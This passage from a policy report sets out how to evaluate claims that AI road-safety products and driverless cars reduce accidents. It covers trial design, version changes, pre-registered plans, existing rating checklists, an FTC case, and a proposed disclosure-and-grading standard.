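Elvik looked for every randomised experiment on a road safety measure and found experiments on 24 measures, 16 of which had only one. Few experiments showed an effect on accidents, and in most of those, either the randomisation had failed or the effect later faded. Daytime running lights and high-mounted brake lights, for example, seemed to work in the first trials, but the benefit shrank as more cars had them. A light probably attracts less attention when every car has one. The effect of in-cab alerts might also fade as drivers get used to them, so a trial lasting a few months could overstate their long-term value.

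Many of the trials may have found no effect because the measures don't work. Driver training is the clearest case, since repeated trials have consistently found no effect. Other trials may have had too few accidents to detect a modest benefit. It is also easier to randomise training courses and lamps than rebuilt junctions, so the measures tested may not include the most effective ones. Elvik's inventory therefore suggests that a randomised trial of an AI system would often show a smaller effect than the vendor's current figure, but it doesn't show that the system would fail the trial.

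Ezra Hauer, who developed much of the empirical Bayes method, suggested that finding no effect discourages people from running more experiments, which may explain why there are so few. A vendor that already advertises a 75% reduction also has little to gain from a trial.

PIARC gives a different main reason, which is concern about leaving high-risk sites untreated. CASR raises the same problem for speed cameras, where a true experiment would mean deliberately leaving good candidate sites untreated for many years. People who would otherwise have been safe could be hurt at those sites.

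The usual defence of choosing sites by lottery is that authorities already leave most dangerous sites untreated because they cannot afford to treat them all, so a lottery changes only which sites have to wait. But a lottery prevents fewer accidents than treating the worst sites first. Suppose an authority has 35 systems for the 62 junctions with six or more accidents, and each system cuts accidents by 20%. Treating the 35 junctions with the worst records would prevent about 36 accidents in the next period, and treating 35 chosen by lot would prevent about 33. Finding out whether the system works would therefore mean about three more accidents. The difference would be larger if the authority had better information about which junctions are truly dangerous, but it could then treat the few worst without a draw and use lots for the rest.

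The objection also assumes that the measure is beneficial. Kallberg's *Reflector posts* reports an experiment on rural roads in Finland with posts that help drivers see the road ahead at night. On roads with an 80 km/h limit and relatively poor alignment, drivers went up to 5 to 10 km/h faster in the dark and injury accidents in darkness rose by 40% to 60%, so these roads were better off without the posts.

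The ethical objection to making some sites wait is strongest when the measure has an established benefit, as fixed speed cameras do, and the wait is long. Staggered installation shortens the wait. *Improving access and efficiency of ischemic stroke treatment across four Canadian provinces* gives this as the reason for choosing a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital eventually gets the improvement. A trial can also compare an AI system with the best existing measure, such as a conventional camera or an officer's choice of patrol site, so that no site goes without protection.

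### When the software changes during the study

Vendors update AI software often, so a long record may provide little evidence about the current version. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed this out when Google's cars had driven 1.9 million miles. Google and Tesla kept updating their software, so the newest versions had driven far fewer miles than the companies' totals.

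Pooling crash data across software versions can hide an update that makes the system more dangerous. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet has 100 injury crashes in its first 100 million miles, then installs an update and has 40 in the next 20 million. The pooled record is 140 crashes in 120 million miles, which is 71% below the human rate. But the updated version has 2 crashes per million miles, which is twice the earlier rate and only 50% below the human rate.

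Scanlon and colleagues describe five periods, or reporting windows, that an evaluator could use.

| Window | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One software version | Describes the system now on the road | May never have enough miles |
| Successive blocks of equal mileage | Shows trends, with enough data in each block | A block can mix versions |
| The most recent miles, updated continuously | Close to the current system | Still mixes recent versions |
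| A period chosen to match the human data | Allows for changes in human crash rates | Leaves out the latest driving |
| All miles ever driven | Most data, so best for rare crashes | Responds slowly when the system changes |

Evaluators also need to define what counts as a new version, since updates range from small bug fixes to rewritten driving models. Deaths are too rare to judge each version separately. At Waymo's recent pace of about 51 million miles a quarter, a version that lasted six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, evaluators using the rule of three could conclude only that the version's death rate was below about 13 per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the human average.

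A company can compare versions more efficiently by running them at the same time. If it installs an update in a randomly chosen half of its cars, both halves will face the same weather, traffic and streets. In a city trial, the vendor could freeze the software until the trial ends. If regular updates are part of what the city is buying, the trial can allow them and log their dates. The result then applies to the product as the vendor maintained it, not to any one version.

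### Checking often and choosing the best result

AI systems report data continuously, so companies can check the results every month and announce them when they look good. This raises the risk of concluding that a system works when it doesn't. An evaluator who tests a system that has no effect at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of finding a significant effect at least once. With ten batches, the chance is about 19%.

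Scanlon and colleagues call it a paradox that more data creates more opportunities to mislead. They add that the estimates will eventually settle near the true effect if someone keeps updating them. Long after that, people may still be citing an announcement made when the estimate happened to look favorable.

Some statistical tests let evaluators check results before all the data are in. With five planned checks, requiring significance at about the 1.6% level each time keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed a test in which the evaluator sets two limits in advance, one for "works" and one for "does not work", and stops if the evidence crosses either limit after a new batch of data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on assisted and automated driving, cites this work.

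Publishing only the best site's result misleads more as the number of sites grows. This may have been a problem with the two roads in Las Vegas. With ten roads that each average 100 accidents a year, the largest fall from one year to the next will average about 22% by chance alone. A vendor running ten pilots of a product that does nothing could therefore announce a larger reduction than Waycare's 17%. Testing many outcomes creates the same problem. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless system has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level.

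### Fixing the plan in advance

Evaluators can mostly avoid choosing methods to suit the results by publishing a dated plan before they have any results. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing the human benchmark while a fleet has driven few or no miles, so that outside experts can criticise it before anyone knows which method would make the fleet look safer. They suggest that the plan include the research questions, the data sources, the treatment of confounders, the crash outcomes and a calculation of when to expect statistically significant results. They also want evaluators to choose the reporting window before any analysis.

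Here is what a plan could look like for a city with 120 eligible junctions, each averaging four injury accidents a year:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Sites | All 120 junctions, listed by name; a public draw gives cameras to 60 now and 60 at the end |
| Outcome | Injury accidents in police records within 300 metres of each junction |
| Window | 18 months, starting two months after the cameras go live |
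| Version | Updates allowed; the vendor logs the date and content of each |
| Smallest effect of interest | A 20% reduction, with about 360 accidents expected in the group without cameras |
| Looks at the data | One, at the end |
| Publication | The overall result for all 120 junctions, whatever it is |

The two-month delay excludes the settling-in period, when drivers are still getting used to the cameras. PIARC recommends a similar delay before measuring how a new scheme affects behaviour. The city should also pair junctions with similar records before the draw, because an unlucky draw could put most of the dangerous junctions in one group.

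In a paper on whether road safety should copy medicine's methods, Hutchinson discusses double-blinding, in which neither participants nor researchers know who is getting the treatment. Drivers have to know about a camera for it to deter them, but the people who classify accidents don't need to know which junctions have one.

Publishing the plan lets readers spot later changes, though it doesn't make a weak study strong. If the vendor later reports only rear-end crashes, or only the best 12 months, anyone can compare the announcement with the plan.

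The plan should also state what a disappointing result would mean. If both groups had 360 accidents, the 95% interval for the cameras' effect would run from a 14% fall to a 16% rise in accidents. That would rule out the 20% reduction the city hoped for, but the cameras might still prevent one accident in ten. Finding out whether they do would take more than six years at these junctions.

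## A standard of evidence for claims of fewer accidents

Publishing a plan is voluntary, and so is publishing most of the data readers need to judge a claimed fall in accidents. Several groups have written checklists or rating systems for studies that make these claims. Each group wrote for a particular kind of system or reader, so no single list covers AI cameras, crash-prediction software, fleet products and driverless cars.

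### Existing checklists and ratings

The most detailed checklist is for driverless cars. Experts from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington in January 2024, and some of them then wrote the fifteen recommendations in *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024). RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Five recommendations cover the quality of a study, five its transparency and five the interpretation of its results. They break down into 43 items, 27 required and 16 recommended. "Required" means that researchers should do it if it applies and the data allow.

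Two of the recommendations would improve almost any accident claim. If researchers cannot remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look less safe, so that readers can treat the result as a minimum estimate of the safety benefit. They should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1,000,000 miles per crash where human drivers drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers drive 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

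The checklist has gaps even for driverless cars. Correcting for differences in exposure, such as road type, is only recommended, although road type could explain most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. No item covers whether the analysis was specified in advance or who carried it out. The checklist also omits regression to the mean and accident migration, which the group had no reason to cover because robotaxis aren't sent to accident blackspots.

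The Federal Highway Administration runs the CMF Clearinghouse, a public database of crash modification factors for changes to roads. A crash modification factor is the number by which to multiply expected crashes once a measure is in place, so 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes. The Clearinghouse gives each factor one to five stars, and in 2021 it switched to a 150-point scale for awarding them. A before-after study can earn up to 55 points for its data, 75 for its design and statistics, and 20 for a statistically significant result. A factor needs 75 points for three stars, 110 for four and 135 for five.

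The scoring sheet, CMF Clearinghouse's *Before-After Rating Fields*, gives 25 points for dealing with regression to the mean, 10 for changes in traffic, 10 for trends and 5 for accident migration. Because the points are added together, a study that ignored regression to the mean could still earn 125 points and four stars. The study in the published sheet earned 130 points despite getting none for the size of its comparison group, which was small or unknown. Readers may trust such a rating too much. TxDOT's *CMF Clearinghouse*, part of a Texas transport department manual, describes the stars as indicating a factor's reliability and quality.

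The 20 points for statistical significance also favour measures that appear to work. Even a careful trial that finds no effect, like the German trial of wildlife reflectors, would presumably earn none of these points, so it could not get five stars.

The US Justice Department has a stricter rule for rating crime-prevention programmes. According to CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings*, a study must be free of any serious threat to its validity, including regression to the mean, to meet acceptable standards, however large its sample.

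Both approaches depend on what researchers report. When the Clearinghouse applied the new scale to its existing factors, 114 of them fell from four or five stars to one or two. Ratings changed most often because a study had not reported its number of crashes or sites, which Waycare's announcement also omits.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises officials who introduce AI into public services to consider an experiment first, because they can usually control who has access to a digital system and when. They can randomise access, the timing of access, or encouragement to use the system. In the last design, everyone has the system but only a randomly chosen group gets training or reminders. A haulage firm that already has cameras in every lorry could still use this design by coaching drivers at a random half of its depots,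 though it would learn only the added effect of the coaching. If an experiment isn't feasible, the guidance suggests a cut-off score or a staggered introduction.

None of its four worked examples concerns accidents, which are hard to evaluate mainly because they are rare. Officials are also supposed to keep their plans flexible enough to cope with changes to the AI, which conflicts with fixing a plan in advance. The government's general evaluation guide has also moved towards flexibility. The Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a new annex on "Test and Learn", in which teams adjust a scheme repeatedly before measuring its full impact. An evaluator can reconcile the two aims by fixing the sites, outcome and comparison group in advance and logging every change to the software.

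Lin and colleagues begin with the claim instead of the data. In what they call an "evaluation contract", the claimant writes down the assumptions that connect the two. The contract covers five possible mismatches:

- The thing measured is not the ability claimed, as with Kodiak's driver-safety score of 98.
- The count has no suitable measure of exposure.
- The system ran under different conditions from those in the claim.
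- Events were more likely to enter the record for one system than for another.
- Someone with an interest in the result controls the data or the choice of comparison.

The contract suits any AI system, and it is the only one of these tools that focuses on control of the data. But it remains a concept. Even if two claimants completed it honestly, a city would still not know which had the better evidence.

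Scanlon and colleagues ask for published mileage, early benchmarks, a reporting window chosen in advance, and independent oversight. They would accept peer review, access for outside researchers, or joint studies with a credible third party as sufficient oversight. A company could therefore meet the oversight request with a journal article based on data that outsiders never see. All five researchers work at Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, so their proposals would be a greater burden on its rivals. That is no reason to reject the proposals, since rivals' claims can't be checked without the same data.

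### Who holds the data

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not their mileage or how much of it a person supervised, according to IIHS. The regulator designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, so the omission makes sense.

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes. It has also collected testing mileage and disengagements, when the automation stopped driving during a test. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports left out driving in other states, and that tests and commercial services came under different rules. The state's motor vehicle department does not present the reports as a comparison of companies. California has since adopted rules that expand safety reporting.

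In July 2026, Waymo was still the only company publishing its mileage, and IIHS president David Harkey said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Researchers without mileage data sometimes estimate how much cars were driven from a type of crash that the system should not affect, a method called induced exposure. Suppose cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 40 pedestrian crashes and were hit from behind 200 times, while similar cars without the system had 60 pedestrian crashes and were also hit from behind 200 times. The equal number of hits suggests that the two groups drove about the same distance, so the system seems to have cut pedestrian crashes by a third.

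The estimate is wrong if the system also changes how often cars are hit from behind, which is the stand-in for distance driven. If the cars with automatic braking drove just as far but were hit from behind only 180 times, the estimated reduction would be 26%. According to Scanlon and colleagues, an industry partnership with real mileage data found that cars with automatic braking may in fact be hit from behind slightly less often. The method is probably unsuitable for driverless cars, because their software influences every kind of crash.

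Lin and colleagues note that the organisation with the best data often has the most to gain from a good result. They do not want to exclude operators, since that would make many evaluations impossible, so they recommend outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication. They also warn that a company may be unable to recover data on exposure or failures that it did not record from the start. A buyer should therefore settle access to data in the contract, before the system goes live.

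### A regulator's case against an AI safety claim

Published claims of fewer accidents are often advertisements, and US law bans deceptive advertising. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv Technologies over its AI weapons scanners, which were in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The agency alleged that a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. When the school made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

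Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a magistrate judge signed the order on December 5. The text is in FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv may now make claims about its products' performance, the use of AI, or the results of tests only if it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. That means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate.

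The same wording would set a demanding standard for accident claims. Road-safety researchers have known for decades that plain before-after comparisons at dangerous sites give unreliable results, so a vendor could not easily call this a generally accepted method. The wording would be less useful in a dispute between accepted methods. For example, Graham and colleagues' two estimates for the same English cameras differed by a factor of two.

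The order let some schools cancel their contracts within 60 days, but not those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had already had a chance to judge the scanners. A school can test a scanner by carrying a knife through it, but a city that tries an accident-prevention system at ten junctions for 30 days can expect about three accidents in total, which is too few to judge whether the system works. Buyers of accident-prevention systems therefore depend more on the seller's evidence than Evolv's customers did.

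The order binds only Evolv, which denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. But all five commissioners voted for the case, and *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) called the action important for stopping deception in the market for school security screening. The agency had also announced five other cases over AI claims that autumn, so it evidently considers existing law enough to act against such claims.

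### Nine disclosures and five grades

The standard below is this report's own proposal. It draws on the RAVE checklist for most of its treatment of data and uncertainty, on the Clearinghouse for its concern with the choice of sites, and on Lin and colleagues for its questions about who controls the data. A claimant makes nine disclosures, from which anyone can work out the grade.

| Disclosure | What the claimant publishes | A claim that lacked it |
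|---|---|---|
| Choice of sites, fleets or drivers | Who chose them, when, and which years of accident records they used | Waycare gave no reason for choosing its stretch of Interstate 15 |
| All sites | Results for every place or customer that started, including those that stopped | Samsara does not say what happened to fleets that cancelled |
| Exposure | Traffic or miles, divided by place and type of road | The Autosteer figure left out millions of miles |
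| Comparison group | Who is in it and how it differs from the treated group | Tesla compared its cars with much older vehicles |
| Outcome | What counts as an accident, who records it, and any change in recording | Samsara does not define a crash |
| Other measures | Dates of other safety measures in both groups | San Bernardino's result included a fall in crashes that its signals do not target |
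| Software version | Dates of updates, and when the system was switched on | Bellevue's lidar test did not say whether the counting had changed |
| Uncertainty | Accident counts and a 95% interval | Bellevue gave percentages for its signals without counts |
| Analyst | Who did the analysis, who paid, who can see the data, and the date of any plan | Kodiak's score came from its own camera supplier, at Kodiak's request |

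If a disclosure is missing, the reader should assume the least favourable answer that is still plausible. This extends the RAVE group's preference for cautious assumptions from researchers to readers. It also gives vendors with good answers a reason to publish them.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A surrogate measure only | A claim about near misses, speeds or violations, but none about accidents |
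| 1 | Accidents before and after, at sites somebody chose or among customers who chose the product | Setting up a proper evaluation |
| 2 | Accidents corrected for selection, trend and exposure | Advertising a reduction, or renewing a contract |
| 3 | Grade 2, plus totals for the whole area or fleet, a plan published before the results, and data open to independent analysts | A subsidy or a legal mandate |
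| 4 | Grade 3, plus assignment by chance or by a published threshold, or a similar result from an independent team using data the claimant does not control | Removing another safety measure |

Each grade requires everything in its row. As in the Justice Department's ratings, a study that ignores regression to the mean can't make up for it with more sites.

The grade describes how well a study separates the system's effect from everything else, not how large that effect is. A study could provide grade 4 evidence that a system does not reduce accidents. The decision should therefore also depend on the 95% interval, especially the end that shows the smallest benefit.

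The required grade rises with the harm a mistake would cause. Advertising needs grade 2 because the people who see an advertisement cannot check its claims, and a company with only grade 1 evidence can leave the percentage out. Renewing a contract is easier to reverse. A city with weaker evidence could reasonably renew a cheap system once if the vendor agrees to supply the data for a grade 2 study before the next renewal.

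Subsidies and mandates need more evidence because they spread a system to places unlike those where it was tested. They also use public money that could have paid for other measures. A national subsidy for cameras that only push accidents onto the next street would be a waste, so the evidence has to cover the surrounding area too.

Removing an existing protection is the riskiest of these decisions. Suppose a city wants to replace speed cameras, which cut injury accidents by 15%, with an AI system that is estimated to cut them by 20%, with an interval from 5% to 33%. If the true effect is 5%, injury accidents will rise by 12% (0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12), even though the system's estimate is better than the cameras' 15%. The city should keep the cameras until the lower end of the interval is above 15%, or run both.

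A grade applies only to one outcome, one system and the conditions in the study. Severe crashes often have different causes from minor ones, so evidence about injuries does not support a grade for deaths. A grade for one company's system also does not apply to a competitor's similar product.

### Grades for the main claims

| Claim | Grade | Main reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waycare: 17% fewer primary crashes in Las Vegas | 1 | No baseline or crash counts | Yearly counts for the road, and the date the agencies chose it |
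| Samsara: crash rates about 75% lower | 1 | The first and last months mostly cover different fleets | The same fleets throughout, set against similar fleets without the product |
| Bellevue: over 45% fewer near misses | 0 | It counts no accidents | Injury accidents at many more junctions |
| Chinese city: 8.3% fewer accidents | 2 | The search for displaced accidents stops at 300 metres | City-wide totals, a plan made in advance and open data |
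| Autosteer: crash rate almost 40% lower | 1 | Missing miles inflated the earlier crash rate | Complete mileage for every car, and a comparison group |
| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | 3 | Outside researchers still depend on Waymo's mileage | An independent audit of the mileage |

Waycare's grade is generous because it rests on the assumption that the 17% is measured against the same road's earlier record. The Nevada follow-up would also get grade 1, because Waycare did not show that the hours with and without patrols were otherwise alike.

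Samsara and Autosteer have the same grade for different reasons. Samsara's cameras may well have reduced its customers' crashes, but the published data are not enough to determine by how much. The data behind Autosteer's 40% figure provide no support for it.

The Chinese study by Cheng and colleagues was well designed, accounting for the choice of junctions and the city's general trend, but its headline figure of 8.3% probably understates its own result by a factor of about three. Its grade of 2 is slightly generous on exposure, because the study's test for displaced accidents would have missed drivers who avoided the cameras altogether.

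Waymo could reasonably get grade 4, because IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes. But IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures, so an error in them would mean correcting both studies. Even grade 3 is somewhat lenient, because Waymo has refined its method since it first published the benchmark.

Waymo's claim of fewer injury crashes gets Grade 3 in the cities where it has driven enough. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries comes from a similar method, but IIHS did not test it separately. Waymo has no grade for deaths, and operators that don't publish their mileage have no grade at all.

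The standard can be too strict. The three estimates of around 15% for England's fixed speed cameras reach only grade 2 because they cover just the collisions near the cameras, which seems harsh for one of the best-studied measures in road safety. An authority could reasonably accept agreement between separate teams in place of a plan published in advance, but it would still need to know whether accidents had moved to other roads.

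### Cost, delay and commercial secrecy

Small cities have the strongest objection to this standard. A town with ten eligible junctions, each averaging four accidents a year, would need almost nine years of records before installation and another nine after it to detect a 20% reduction. Even very careful analysis would not shorten this by much.

Such a town shouldn't run its own trial. If six towns with 20 eligible junctions each bought the same system, they could pool them into one trial with 120 junctions, enough for the 18-month plan described earlier. Each town would draw lots among its own junctions, so differences between towns would affect both groups equally. The vendor is the natural organiser because it knows all its customers and benefits from a good result, but somebody else should hold the draw and analyse the data.

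A town that doesn't join a trial can still rely on a grade earned elsewhere if conditions are similar. It can also make most of the disclosures cheaply, since they are lists, dates and counts. Its police force may be able to plan a trial without hiring a statistician. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, advice on AI tools for British forces, calls a randomised trial the most robust method and refers readers to a toolkit with step-by-step instructions. The UK government asks that evaluations be proportionate to a project's risk and to how much can be learned from it.

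Delay can lead to avoidable deaths. Scanlon and colleagues note that about 108 people a day died on American roads in 2024, and argue that such deaths continue while the country waits to adopt technology that works. In the 120-junction plan, 60 junctions go without the system for 18 months. If the system cuts accidents by 20%, installing it there earlier could prevent about 72 accidents.

But buying the wrong system also causes accidents. Suppose the AI system does nothing, and the city could have spent the same money on a measure that cuts accidents by 15%. Across 120 junctions, that mistake leads to about 72 extra accidents every year until somebody notices it. The trial leads to that many extra accidents only once, and only if the city could otherwise have installed every system on the first day. Most cities install equipment in stages anyway.

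The standard also doesn't stop anyone from putting a system on the road. Waymo collected its grade 3 evidence while carrying passengers. A vendor can sell its product from the beginning, and needs the evidence only before advertising a percentage reduction in accidents or asking for a subsidy.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some data secret. Detailed location records from a robotaxi could reveal where passengers live, and a vendor may not want competitors to know which fleets are its customers. Neither concern prevents companies from publishing totals. Waymo releases its mileage by small map squares, not by trip. Samsara could publish each fleet's monthly crashes and miles under a code number, although it might have to leave out a few fleets that are easy to recognise from their size.

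Where even totals are too sensitive, a third party can hold the data. The US government and carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market study driver assistance features this way. The MITRE Corporation receives the companies' data under rules that protect trade secrets and stop competitors from identifying one another. Scanlon and colleagues cite its reports as a model. The arrangement works well for testing whether automatic braking in general prevents crashes. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two brands, because the protection that persuades companies to take part also hides which of them has the better system. An intermediary could solve this by confirming a single company's figures at that company's request, which would be enough to support an advertisement.

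Evaluators need to know when the system was on, which version was running, where it operated and what happened there. None of the nine disclosures requires a company to reveal its code, its training data or how its model works.
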